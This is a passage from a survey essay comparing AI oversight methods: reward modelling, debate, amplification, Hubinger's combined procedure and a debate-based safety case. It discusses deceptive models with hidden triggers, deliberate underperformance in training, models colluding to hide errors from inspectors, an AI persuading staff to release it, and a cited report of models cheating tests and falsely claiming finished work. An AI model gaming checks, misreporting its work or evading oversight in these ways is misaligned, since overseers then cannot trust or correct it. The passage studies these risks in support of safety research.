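where ε is the error that each round adds and c is how strongly the previous round's error carries over. If ε is 2 and c is 0.5, the error never exceeds 4%. If c is 1.2, it passes 50% by the tenth round. Leike and colleagues suggest that groups of agents, or agents trained to look for mistakes, might dampen errors. If the errors stay within bounds and reward modelling works at each step, one could argue by induction that the whole series of agents is aligned. They present this as a research question and report no experiment with the recursive method.

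### Separating the goal from the behaviour

In CIRL, a single robot infers what the person wants and acts on it. Recursive reward modelling divides these tasks between two models, which normally train at the same time. The reward model learns what to achieve, and the agent learns how to achieve it.

Leike and colleagues describe CIRL as a formal model of reward modelling but have two objections to using it as a method. It replaces the problem of specifying a reward function with the problem of specifying starting probabilities over reward functions. It also assumes that the person knows her own reward function, in which case she might write it down and give it to an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent. People usually know only some of their preferences and may find it easier to reveal the rest by judging outcomes.

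Separating the reward model from the agent brings back the danger in Shah's example of an estimator and an actor, because the agent may earn reward by influencing the evidence the reward model learns from. Leike and colleagues list interference with human feedback as one form of reward tampering. But separation also lets people inspect the learned goal directly. Leike and colleagues reproduce results from nine Atari games that compare a reward model learned from human preferences with the game's real score. The two matched well in Beamrider, Hero and Q*bert, and badly in Private Eye, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge.

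Those experiments also showed the danger of training the agent entirely separately from the reward model. When the researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent, the agent's score from the reward model rose while its real score in the game collapsed. Leike and colleagues therefore want people to give feedback throughout training and close loopholes as the agent finds them.

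Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recommend the opposite. They argue that a reward model that develops alongside one agent becomes tied to it, so developers must repeat the work for every new system. Their reward model learns from records of expert behaviour before any agent is involved. In simplified form, training makes

E[R(s)] over expert examples − E[R(s)] over counterexamples

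as large as possible, where R(s) is the reward for situation s. A group of AI auditors then looks for situations that the model scores wrongly. Some attack it, and others direct them to areas that nobody has tested. Human experts label the most informative flaws, and each proposed repair has to pass automated tests and receive an expert's approval. CIRL has a small part here, since agents built on it could learn from the experts and suggest repairs.

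The paper illustrates one repair in a three-dimensional toy world but reports no experiments. Malomgré and Simoens rely on auditors to find loopholes before a trained agent exploits them, and the frozen Atari reward models suggest how that could fail. They also plan to monitor the agents that use the reward model. Resemblance to expert behaviour is also an imperfect measure of value. A treatment plan better than anything in the records might score badly because it looks unfamiliar, and doctors' past decisions would not show how this patient weighs comfort against living longer.

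### Using debate or smaller tasks to supply the reward

Debate can take the helper's place in the layered design. Sukovic and Radanovic (2024), in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, tested an early version on the hospital records of 18,585 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI chose among 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Two debaters then argued over whether its choice was better than that of a baseline AI, each revealing three of the 44 measurements in the patient's record. A judge model saw only those six measurements and picked the better-supported treatment. The first AI trained on

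r = (1 − λ) rᵉ + λ rᵈ,

where rᵉ rewards good medical outcomes, rᵈ rewards winning the debate and λ sets the balance between them.

The judge model picked the right treatment 65% of the time when it saw six random measurements, and nearly 90% of the time when a trained agent chose all six to support the right treatment. In a harder test, these agents faced an adversary trained specifically to mislead the judge about their evidence. The judge's accuracy held at about 85% for agents that had learned through debate, but fell to 38% for an agent that had learned to present evidence without an opponent.

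These results are weaker evidence about human values, because no person judged a debate. Sukovic and Radanovic assumed that a human judge would always prefer the treatment the clinician had given, and paired it with a random alternative. They trained the judge model on those labels and randomly chosen measurements before the debates took place. Debate helped the model apply a standard it had already learned, but the model never learned from better-informed judgements. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) has since applied debate to training language models, again with an AI as the judge.

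Another variant builds on amplification. Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025), in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, start from the worry that people's values change while a trained reward model stays the same. They propose retraining a human-level AI regularly on people's current judgements. A more capable planner splits each hard task into parts, and the human-level AI solves and judges them. The planner then assembles the parts, and a rule-based program checks whether the result is correct. Its reward is

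R + r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ,

where R scores the correctness of the whole solution and each rᵢ is the human-level AI's judgement of one part.

Nobody directly judges whether the whole solution respects people's values. The proposal instead relies on what Mai and colleagues call "part-to-complete generalization", the hypothesis that a planner trained on well-aligned parts will also learn to combine them in an aligned way. They give an example in which this fails. An AI has to book a restaurant that suits everyone in a group. It is good at asking people what they like, finding a restaurant that suits them all and booking a table. But if it books every restaurant anyone mentions before looking for one they all like, the group ends up with unwanted reservations. The patient's plan could fail in the same way if every hospital visit were reasonable but together they used up the time she wanted to spend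 at home.

Mai and colleagues suggest limiting how the planner can combine parts, keeping the parts difficult enough that little complexity is left for the assembly, and asking the human-level AI to judge a summary of the whole. They ran no experiments. They also argue that recursive reward modelling removes people entirely after the first round, whereas in Leike and colleagues' own account people give feedback in every round but do a shrinking share of the work. The concern about changing values still applies, because a person who sees only summaries from several layers of helpers may not notice that the system is working from her old priorities.

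### Google DeepMind's plan for amplified oversight

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for AI that matches or exceeds the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The plan adopts much of the layered design. In it, "amplified oversight" means using AI to improve human supervision. The goal is feedback as good as a person could give if she understood all the AI's reasons for an output and could reflect without limit on the right decision.

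One of their examples is a legal contract several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check it, but a second AI could point to a few flawed lines, which a person could then compare with what the contract was meant to do. The plan covers AI-written critiques, debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling. It focuses mostly on debate, partly because of its theoretical properties and partly because language models now make it possible to test some aspects of it.

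This oversight would take too much effort to apply to everything an AI does. The plan therefore adds an automated judge, usually a reward model or a prompted language model, to approximate the judgements that the full process would produce. Cases where the automated judge is uncertain should go to the full process. If the patient's AI produced a thousand draft plans in training, a doctor might examine twenty of them with help from debaters, while the automated judge scored the rest.

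The plan includes debate and iterated amplification as oversight methods, but not CIRL. Shah and colleagues cite CIRL when they discuss corrigibility, meaning an AI's willingness to let people correct it, because an agent that is uncertain about its goal may have some of the benefits of a corrigible one. They think developers could train for corrigibility just by choosing the data and rewards, without a new algorithm. They also want AI agents to clarify a user's preferences where necessary and to ask before taking consequential actions, as CIRL would recommend. Shah had suggested a similar combination of the two oversight methods with CIRL-like behaviour on TalkRL.

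Shah and colleagues accept that evaluators may still be biased even with AI help. People may favour longer answers or answers that match their own views, and a reward model can learn these habits as if they were values. They suggest avoiding situations that produce extreme bias or correcting for it with a model of human behaviour. The second option requires someone to work out which of a person's choices are mistakes, a difficulty that amplification was partly meant to avoid. Shah and colleagues call the plan a roadmap and say that many research problems remain open.

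### Does help lead to a more accurate model of people's values?

There is some evidence that AI help improves people's judgements. Shah and colleagues cite experiments in which AI critiques helped people find problems in written summaries and bugs in computer code. Researchers can count the errors in these tasks. The layered design also requires that a reward model trained on better-informed judgements represent people's values more accurately. A limited search found no study that tested this.

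Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test found, in *RLHS*. They trained chatbots to advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In ordinary training, an evaluator rates the advice straight after the conversation, so a chatbot can earn a high rating by raising false hopes. In their alternative, the evaluator first sees a simulation of what happens after the user acts on the advice. The simulator does not rely on the chatbot's description of the product, so exaggerating does not earn the chatbot a higher rating.

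Two hundred people then used one of two shopping chatbots. Each person had a requirement to meet, such as finding a television with 8K resolution. Participants scored −1 if they bought something that failed the requirement and 0 if they bought nothing. If they bought a suitable product, they scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to the lowest price.

| Average result | Ratings given straight after the conversation | Ratings given after seeing simulated outcomes |
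|---|---|---|
| User's score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The column headings describe how each chatbot was trained. Users liked the two chatbots about equally at first, so ratings collected then would not have shown the large difference in how well each one served them. This is good evidence that telling evaluators about consequences can produce a better assistant.

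The study by Liang and colleagues is weaker evidence about learning values. An AI model gave the ratings used in training, and the experimenters assigned each participant's requirement and fixed the scoring formula in advance. The chatbots in the human study were also trained with a method that learns directly from comparisons, so there was no separate reward model whose accuracy could be measured. The study therefore tested whether feedback was better informed and whether the chatbots behaved better, but not how accurately they learned people's values.

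*EnGRICH* (2026) instead uses critiques written by people to teach reward models how to evaluate, and reports improvements on seven benchmarks. Richer human input can evidently improve a reward model, but these results do not show what happens when AI helps to form that input.

Help from AI could make the learned model of a person's values worse. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 people labelled text for subjective tasks, some with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions made people more confident and moved their labels towards the model's, but did not make them faster. Language models appeared much more accurate when the researchers graded them against the assisted labels. On some labels, a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1 rose by as much as 0.56.

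The suggestions in that experiment were ready-made answers, whereas a debate would give people reasons on both sides, which might influence them less. Even so, the result shows why agreement with assisted judgements is a poor test of whether a reward model has learned someone's values. A helper might correct the patient's mistake about the sixty days in hospital, or it might persuade her that most sensible people would choose the shorter stay. Either way, she would pick plan B and the reward model would learn the same thing.

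## The view that amplification and debate can be trained as one procedure

In the layered design, amplification and debate are alternative ways of helping an evaluator. Irving and Christiano consider them closely related, and in 2020 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed a procedure for training one model with both methods at once.

### Two routes through one tree

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better, as Irving recounted in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). He had been imagining one module that answers a question, a second that explains the answer and a third that explains the explanation, with no clear end to the series. His thinking changed after AlphaGo, a program that learned to play Go at a very high level by searching through possible moves. He noticed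 that if the second module looked for flaws in the answer, and the third for flaws in the second's criticisms, the modules would be playing a zero-sum game, which machine learning handles well.

Suppose a doctor asks whether a treatment plan is safe. The question splits into three: whether the doses are right, whether the drugs interact and whether the tests come early enough. In amplification, copies of the model answer all three sub-questions and the doctor combines the replies. In debate, an opponent picks the reply most likely to be false, perhaps the one about interactions, and the debate examines only that reply and the sub-questions beneath it. Irving described a debate as a single path through the amplification tree. If strong opponents choose the path and never reach a false reply, the doctor has reason to trust the whole tree.

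Irving and colleagues match the parts of the two methods roughly as follows.

| Job | Amplification | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | A model that imitates the team's answers | The first debater, which earns reward by winning |
| Choose what to examine next | A model that imitates the person's sub-questions | The second debater, which earns reward by exposing flaws |
| Decide the result | A model that imitates how the person combines replies | The judge, or a model that predicts the judge's verdict |

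Small changes would bring the methods closer together. Amplification could train its questioner to expose inconsistencies in the answers, and debate could train its agents partly on human-written statements.

In an online discussion with Irving, Christiano described a version of amplification that is very similar to debate. The AI gives two answers, and a person decides which is better after asking the AI sub-questions. Training rewards the AI for answers that people pick. The main difference is how training scores the sub-answers. When a copy of the model answers a sub-question about drug interactions, amplification rewards it as if someone had asked only that question, whereas debate rewards it if the reply helps its side win.

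### Why a debate can be shorter

Irving's main argument for debate over amplification is about depth, the number of steps from the original question to something a person can check. He compared debates of constant depth, O(1), with amplification trees whose depth grows as O(log n), where n is the size of the problem.

Suppose someone wants the best of 1,024 holiday destinations and can reliably compare any two. An amplification tree that halves the list at each level needs log₂ 1,024 = 10 levels. In a debate, one agent names Bali, the other names Alaska if it is better, and the person compares them. The debate takes two turns however long the list is.

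The difference arises because a person can split a question into only a few parts, perhaps two to ten, while a debater can choose from an enormous number of objections. The person may also not know which sub-question would reveal the flaw. Irving gave the example of people assessing a job applicant whose name influences them without their noticing. They could split the decision into questions about education and experience and never ask whether the name was affecting their answers, whereas a debater could point it out.

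Irving (2019) compared the two methods by complexity class in *Safety at OpenAI*, a set of slides. Each extra turn lets a debate settle a harder class of problem, whereas amplification with a fixed number of steps stays within P, which the idealised judge could already solve alone. Both methods reach PSPACE only when the number of steps can grow with the size of the question.

The advantage depends on strong debaters. In Irving's example, Alice claims that there are no black swans because Bob would have found one. Bob's failure to find one is good evidence only if he is good at finding swans. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a treatment plan has a 50% chance of containing a dangerous interaction. The opponent's silence lowers that chance to 9% if the opponent would find the interaction 90% of the time, but only to 44% if it would find it 20% of the time. Irving doubted that matching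 the debaters' strength would solve this, since both might be too weak. Obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can feasibly locate the error, are a severe form of the same problem.

Some questions also have no short debate in the basic format. If Alice misstates the average height of the world's seven billion people, the debaters have to halve the population about 33 times, as in the prime-counting debate. Irving suggested adding randomness to the game. Alice states an average c, a person is then picked at random, and Alice loses (h − c)² points, where h is that person's height. Her expected loss is smallest when c is the true average, so the debate needs only a couple of steps. Irving had no satisfactory equivalent for vaguer statistical judgements, such as a feeling that it will rain tomorrow.

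Christiano also thought debate's main advantage was that the debaters choose which path to follow, but he saw this as an advantage for training. An error deep in an amplification tree may never come up, because training visits only some of the branches. A debater that gains by exposing the error could steer the discussion towards it.

### Hubinger's procedure

Hubinger first borrowed this idea in *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA* (2019), where IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification. A second model, the adversary, predicts which of two sub-questions the main model will answer badly, and the procedure examines that one further. This saves human time and could help people find errors. A tree that splits in two at each of ten levels contains 2,046 sub-questions, but a person guided by a perfect adversary would find an error after examining at most ten of them. Hubinger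 warned that the two models might cooperate to keep people from examining a particular question.

In this proposal the adversary only guides amplification and does not compete to win a debate. *Synthesizing amplification and debate* (Hubinger, 2020) added a debate, partly because imitation alone may not be enough. Christiano had pointed out that copying an expert exactly is often harder than doing the expert's task, and that an approximate copy may lose what made the original useful. For example, a robot that moves almost exactly like a person picking up a glass may still miss the glass. Debate supplies a reward for success, which can correct such errors.

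As before, let X be the model and Amplifyᴴ(X) the team made up of a person H and copies of X. The procedure is:

1. Draw a question Q from the training set.
2. Ask Amplifyᴴ(X) for its next argument, which should include the answer it supports.
3. Add the argument to the history of the debate, with a record of how the team produced it.
4. Ask Amplifyᴴ(X) whether the argument is a sufficient answer. If not, return to step 2 for the other side's turn.
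5. When the debate ends, ask Amplifyᴴ(X) whether the odd-numbered or even-numbered arguments were more helpful. This decides the winner.
6. Train X on the result of the debate, on how closely its own answers match the team's, and on a penalty for potentially catastrophic behaviour.

To save time, the procedure involves the person only when this seems worthwhile, and otherwise uses X alone. In the patient's case, a team made up of a doctor and copies of X might argue that the plan is safe, and a second such team might argue that the drugs interact badly. A team of the same kind then decides who won. The procedure therefore has no independent judge, and a blind spot that the doctor shares with X could affect both the arguments and the verdict.

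A commenter on the proposal raised two further problems. A weak model might never produce an argument that the team considers sufficient, so the debate would not end. And if the judge finds one answer convincing, X may learn to give it on both odd and even turns, so the two sides would not oppose each other.

### Moving between amplification and debate

One simple version of the training objective makes the following quantity as small as possible:

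L = a · d − b · r + c · p.

Here d measures how far X's answer is from the team's, r is +1 for the winning side and −1 for the losing side, and p is the penalty. The weights a, b and c set how much each part counts.

The first way to move between the methods is to change the weights. X learns only to imitate the team if b is zero, as in amplification, and only to win if a is zero, as in debate. Ignoring the penalty, suppose X can either copy the team's answer exactly and win half its debates, or give a different answer that has d = 0.3 and wins 60%. Copying has d = 0 and an average r of 0, while the other answer has an average r of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If a is 1, training favours the second answer only when b is greater than 1.5.

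Hubinger suggested gradually reducing one of the weights to zero, which he called annealing. He also considered rewarding X for winning only while its imitation stays above a minimum standard, or counting imitation as part of the reward.

The other way is to change the length of the debate. If the team always accepts the first argument, no opponent speaks and the procedure reduces to amplification. The more often the team asks for another argument, the closer it comes to debate. Hubinger liked this because the procedure would use amplification when that works and switch to debate when it does not. But the switch happens only if the team notices that an answer is inadequate. If the first debater reassures the doctor that the drugs are safe together, the doctor may accept the argument and end the debate before anyone can mention the dosing table.

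Hubinger mostly wanted training to end with amplification alone. In the ideal limit, X would then answer like HCH, an endless hierarchy of people consulting copies of themselves. He thought this made the procedure about as likely as pure amplification to be outer aligned, which means having a training objective that rewards the right behaviour. The debate reward would help X learn earlier in training, though X might lose some of what it learned from debating once it was no longer rewarded for winning.

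### The penalty for catastrophic behaviour

A model that gives good answers in training may still behave dangerously later. Hubinger had set out a method for reducing this risk in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary looks for inputs that make a model misbehave, but some of these inputs are too hard to construct. For example, a deceptive model might behave well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number whose factors nobody had published at the time. The adversary would have to factor the number to trigger the misbehaviour in training.

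The relaxed version asks only for a description of a situation, such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048". The amplified model then inspects X and estimates

P(the situation arises) × P(X behaves unacceptably, given the situation).

Training penalises X when an adversary can find descriptions for which the risk is large. The risk is the proportion of cases that fit the description multiplied by the proportion of those cases in which X behaves unacceptably. For example, if 2% of patients cannot get a second opinion, and X would give unacceptable advice to 5% of them, this description contributes a risk of 0.1%.

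These estimates require tools for looking inside X. The debate history includes a record of how each team reached its arguments, so opponents can inspect the reasoning as well. Irving had a similar idea for debate, in which Bob could win by pointing to a malicious thought in Alice's network instead of just accusing her of having one.

X helps to oversee itself, so if it is deceptive, the team that relies on copies of it may not report the deception. Hubinger thought that having people in the team would help, especially early in training, and that an older, trusted copy of X could do the checking. Even so, he called the combined procedure's inner alignment "quite questionable". He later included the design in a comparison of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI.

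### The rock-paper-scissors objection

The usual argument for debate is that self-play in a zero-sum game should lead to an equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy, and that in a well-designed debate this equilibrium should be honest. In the discussion of Hubinger's proposal, Shah questioned whether this reasoning still applies when the model (X) advises a person (H), since H produces the argument and does not behave like a player in a zero-sum game.

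His example was a model that advises someone playing rock-paper-scissors. The best strategy is to play each move a third of the time. This person follows advice to play rock or scissors, but when told to play paper plays rock a third of the time. To make the person's actual play uniform, the model has to recommend paper 50% of the time, scissors 33% and rock 17%:

- paper: ⅔ × 50% = 33%
- scissors: 33%
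- rock: 17% + ⅓ × 50% = 33%

The best advice for winning is therefore different from the best way to play. But imitation would train the model to recommend what the person plays, which is rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. The person would then play paper only 22% of the time. If the model kept imitating the person, it would recommend paper 22% of the time, then 15%, and eventually almost never. Rock would rise towards 67%, and an opponent who always played paper would win two games in three.

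Something similar could happen in the patient's case if the doctor habitually softens warnings. X would have to exaggerate a risk for her to describe it accurately, but imitation would train X to soften its own warnings, which she would then soften further.

Shah suggested that this problem might be avoidable. If people trust H enough to use amplification, they already expect the team to do better than X alone, so H should not be making X's advice worse. But he noted that the imitation objective might still conflict with giving the best advice.

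Hubinger replied that he was not very worried about changing the debate equilibrium, because he mostly wanted the procedure to end up as amplification. He also expected X and Amplifyᴴ(X) to become nearly the same in most cases. If they did, shifting the weights towards debate should recover the original equilibrium.

The first part of the reply is reasonable, but if training ends with amplification, the argument that honest play wins debates no longer supports trusting the final model. Trust in it then depends on the person's ability to split questions and combine answers. The second part does not work in Shah's example, where the model's advice and the person's play match only when the model never recommends paper, a strategy far from the equilibrium. The second part is more plausible when the person passes on good advice faithfully or improves it.

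### The missing place for values

Like amplification, Hubinger's procedure has no explicit step for learning what anyone values. The debate gives H's values one more way to influence the model, through her verdict on which side was more helpful. If the doctor plays H, a debater might point out that nobody has asked the patient about comfort, but the procedure has no way to get her answer. To combine all three methods, a designer would have to let the model question the patient and reward it for using her answers well.

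### What researchers have built so far

A limited search up to December 2026 found no implementation of Hubinger's procedure. Several experiments use parts of it.

The closest method found is a training loop in *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, by Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025). Several language models answer a question and criticise each other's reasoning for up to five rounds. If they still disagree, they take a majority vote. One model is then trained on the results and replaces its earlier version in the group, and the loop repeats. This resembles amplification and distillation, with a group discussion in place of a person and assistants. But there is no judge, and the main reward is for matching the group's answer rather than for winning the debate.

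After one round, six models gained an average of 8.9 percentage points on GSM-Plus, a set of difficult school mathematics problems. Each trained model working alone also did better than a group of three untrained ones, by an average of 2.4 points. The first round produced nearly all the gains, and the smallest models lost accuracy after the second. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports somewhat better results from repetition, with performance peaking in the second or third round in 23 of 24 settings. The later gains were modest; for example, one model's score on a mathematics test rose from 55.0% after the first round to 57.4% after the third.

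These experiments suggest that a single model can learn much of what a group works out. They provide less evidence about Hubinger's design, because agreement is a different goal from winning. In early trials, Srivastava and colleagues found that models often gave up a correct answer to copy another model's confident mistake. This happened in 28% of debates for one small model, and the researchers had to change the instructions to reduce it.

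Other work trains debaters to compete but leaves out amplification. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trains debaters on preferences between arguments and adds a supervised term with a weight of only 0.005. This looks a little like Hubinger's mixed objective, but the debaters do not learn to imitate a person working with copies of them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the opponent and all later turns are there only to make the training reward more accurate. Users receive just the first debater's opening answer, much as a distilled model answers without the team that trained it.

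## The view that joining the methods leaves the main problems unsolved

Hubinger added a penalty for catastrophic behaviour to his procedure because he did not expect amplification and debate to prevent it by themselves. Sceptics of the whole approach also doubt that a good reward produces a model with good aims, that people's assisted judgements are the right thing to learn from, and that anyone can check answers to ethical questions quickly enough to train on them.

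### A good reward may not produce a good goal

CIRL, debate and amplification each specify what an AI should achieve, which is a question of outer alignment. Shah's objection to assistance games, which concerned inner alignment, applies to all three methods. A model that earns a perfect score for its treatment plans may be trying to serve patients or just to get plans approved, and the difference would matter only once it could get a bad plan past the judge.

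Some evidence suggests that models seek the appearance of success. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' tests on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples. These results show that models exploit weak checks when no honest solution exists, but not that they have a hidden aim that would persist under better checking.

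Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, assessed each proposal for outer alignment, inner alignment, the cost of training and the usefulness of the result. Seven of the eleven build on amplification, recursive reward modelling or debate, and he paired each of these with a separate safeguard. Five use relaxed adversarial training, which is also the source of the penalty in his own procedure. Of the other two, one uses periodic inspection and the other uses transparency tools, which examine what happens inside a model.

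| Method | Added safeguard | How the safeguard might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification by imitation | Periodic inspection | A model that has become deceptive may hide this before the next inspection |
| Amplification by imitation | Relaxed adversarial training | The model may learn to pass inspection without being safe |
| Amplification with reward for the team's approval | Relaxed adversarial training | The reward gives the model a reason to fool the person inspecting it |
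| Recursive reward modelling | Relaxed adversarial training | The model may learn long-term strategies, which make deception harder to rule out |
| Debate | Transparency tools that debaters use on each other | Debaters may need deceptive models to practise on |
| Amplification plus a reinforcement-learning reward, such as winning debates | Relaxed adversarial training | The model may learn to influence people by tricking them |
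| Amplification alongside a separate agent, later discarded | Relaxed adversarial training | The agent may do harm before anyone discards it |

None of the eleven proposals Hubinger assessed uses CIRL. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning appears only as a way to improve the first version of a reward model. Hubinger chose which version of each method to assess, so the pairings reflect what he thought necessary and not always what the methods' inventors proposed.

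Hubinger's comparison also suggests that joining methods could make inner alignment harder. Since deception may be difficult to detect directly, he hoped that overseers could verify a simpler property, "myopia". A myopic model chooses its answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to the team's answer, and ignores the answer's later consequences, so it should have no reason to deceive people for later gain. Amplification by imitation suits this test well, but adding a reward for winning debates weakens the test, because an argument's value then depends on later turns. Hubinger also saw a possible benefit, since a model that must explain things to a person to earn reward may become easier to oversee. He did not know which effect would be larger.

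*Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two* disputes the standard behind this objection. It argues that making an AI faithfully pursue one grading procedure is very hard, and unnecessary because people did not acquire their values that way. If so, training only needs to give the model acceptable values, whether or not it pursues the reward. But someone would still have to find out what values a given kind of training produces, and none of the three methods was designed to do that.

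### Rewarding what people find convincing

Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, argues that these methods do not get the reward right. Learning from human feedback, amplification and debate all favour claims that people find convincing and agreeable, which may not be true. A model trained on feedback learns whatever earns approval. In amplification, people choose what to pass on, which shapes the information that reaches the top of the tree. In debate, the debaters try to influence the judge from the start.

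This matters mainly because people's mistakes are systematic rather than random, and people sometimes prefer a falsehood to the truth. Steiner takes recent politics as evidence that nobody is immune. He concludes that a method that works only if people become rational does not solve alignment. He also thinks it is not enough to study deception as a separate problem while continuing to train on an objective that rewards it.

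His argument applies even when every fact is correct. Suppose one debater describes the grandchild's wedding that the patient could attend if she lived three months longer, and the other describes the nights she would spend on a ward. She chooses the longer life if she hears about the wedding last, but less time in hospital if she hears about the ward last. Deciding which choice the AI should learn from requires a view about which influences on her are acceptable, and checking the facts more carefully would not provide one. She may want to be swayed by evidence but not by the order of the speeches.

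Steiner calls such wishes "meta-preferences", meaning preferences about one's own preferences. Debate can respect them only if some argument can always expose an unfair influence without being unfair itself. He compares this hope to the fairness of Go, in which no move can rearrange the board so that the opponent has no chance, though a debater may be able to influence a judge in a way that has a similar effect.

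One critic replied that mistakes that leave people alive and in charge are not the important part of the problem, because people can correct them through experience, innovation and regulation. Steiner wanted more than this, an AI with an incentive to do what is best. The critic's standard is reasonable for errors that people eventually notice, such as a model recommending too many scans. It is less adequate when the error changes how people judge, since the patient persuaded by the last speech may never see her choice as a mistake.

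### Questions without a quick check

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, set out another objection in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019). He describes philosophy as what people do when they have no established method for answering a question. It lets them respond sensibly to unfamiliar situations, but it is very slow. People have worked on some philosophical problems for thousands of years without reaching final answers.

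A proof can settle a mathematical dispute, perhaps after a few rounds of finding and fixing flaws. Dai suggests that no fixed number of rounds may be enough for philosophy. He compares philosophy to a computer that may keep revising its output. Even if the computer eventually settles on the right answer, an observer never knows whether the current answer is final. A debate that stops after ten turns could have the same problem, because the decisive consideration might come up only in a later turn or many years later.

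He also divides philosophical reasoning into three activities:

1. proposing new ideas and arguments;
2. evaluating the ideas and arguments already proposed;
3. changing, in response to them, how one proposes and evaluates later ones.

Machine learning might approximate the second by learning which arguments people accept, then searching for the arguments that score best. The first is harder to learn because there are few examples, and the third because it happens unobserved in people's minds. Dai does not see how anyone could be confident that leaving out the first and third is safe. His objection seems to apply to debate, which trains against a judge's evaluations and has no step that lets the judge's way of thinking mature over years.

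Dai raised the matter again in 2025, in the discussion beneath an online summary of a paper by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The paper argued that debate could make an AI safe in some settings if human judgements were good enough. Dai worried that debates would present judges with questions unlike any they had considered. A judge might give a confused answer, need a very long time to think, or be manipulated by an input the way a language model is by a "jailbreak".

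Irving, one of the paper's authors, broadly agreed with the concern. He hoped to find protocols that report uncertainty when the questions in a debate differ too much from the ones people usually get right. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* develops this idea. He also suggested writing parts of a subject as formal rules, so that the system would need fewer human judgements.

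Dai replied that there is no quick way to become confident in such rules. In decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, formal proposals that looked good at first turned out to have flaws. Irving answered with the example of Newtonian physics, which is wrong but reliable within limits that people can describe. If AIs discover a better theory than the one people have, debate may show people that a question lies outside the limits of their theory, even if it cannot teach them the better one. People could then decline to rely on an answer.

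The drawback is that people could not use everything their AIs know. Irving accepted that this would fail if surviving a competition between AIs depended on having the better theory, but he thought there was a fair chance of avoiding that situation. Dai doubted that people can describe where their philosophical theories are reliable, the way they can with Newton's laws. He seems to have the stronger case on this point, because physicists know the speeds and distances at which they have tested Newton's laws, and there is no comparable record for theories of what makes a life go well. Irving's proposal is more promising for subjects in which people can recognise the limits of their knowledge.

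### The safety case for debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) is the most explicit reply to these doubts. It outlines a safety case for a slightly superhuman AI that does AI research inside a company. A safety case sets out the evidence and reasoning for believing that people can use a system safely in a particular setting. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It runs for perhaps 12 hours, does what would take people one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. Staff then reset the data centre.

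The argument for outer alignment has four premises:

- **Debate.** The game makes honesty the best strategy, even for debaters with realistic computing power.
- **Exploration guarantees.** There is evidence that the debaters are not avoiding strategies that would earn them much more reward. Deliberate avoidance, called exploration hacking, would stop training from reinforcing those strategies.
- **A solution to obfuscated arguments.** A debater cannot profit from an argument whose flaw neither side can feasibly find.
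- **Good human input.** People, or models that imitate them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that debates put to them.

Nobody can check every answer against the truth, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure that would develop every possible argument and counterargument and ask a simulated human judge about every branch. They assume this procedure would nearly always be right. Debate then has to reach almost the same answers while following a single branch.

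#### Training during use

The reply to the inner alignment objection is to keep training the agent while people use it. Debates assess its actions as well as its answers, and the same reward continues to correct it, so a model that behaved well only in training would still be under pressure to be honest. The final paper must pass a stricter test, in which a separately trained checker debates it several times. Staff use the paper only if it passes every time.

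This works only if the setting is low-stakes, meaning that a few bad decisions cannot do much damage. If ρ is the most that one decision can cost and k is the delay before retraining, ρk must be small compared with everything at stake. With a perfect training objective, the total shortfall over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, grows no faster than

ρ k √T.

Suppose, ignoring constants, that ρ is 1 and k is 10. The shortfall is at most 1,000 over 10,000 decisions and 10,000 over a million, so the maximum average loss per decision falls from 0.1 to 0.01. But the bound would offer no protection if a single decision could lose everything.

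Buhl and colleagues assume that each remaining error is as harmful as possible. If the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and errs in 1% of them, it makes ten errors on average. The company would have to show that sabotaging the research takes far more than ten errors, and that the agent cannot coordinate its errors across runs.

They say current techniques do not make this a strong argument, and they do not yet know how to obtain exploration guarantees. One idea is to keep one debater fixed and train its opponent further. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably not holding back. In the discussion of UK AISI's summary, a critic objected that a full guarantee would require getting an AI to reveal anything it knows that people could verify, including a password it would never produce by trial and error. The critic thought this almost as hard as alignment itself. Another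 critic doubted that the AI would stay confined, because it might persuade someone to release it. One of the paper's authors agreed that the low-stakes claim was the weakest part of the argument.

#### Why moral deliberation is left out

The safety case avoids much of Dai's objection by covering only conceptual and empirical questions about AI research. It excludes questions that involve value judgements, partly because Buhl and colleagues expect less systematic human bias on the remaining questions.

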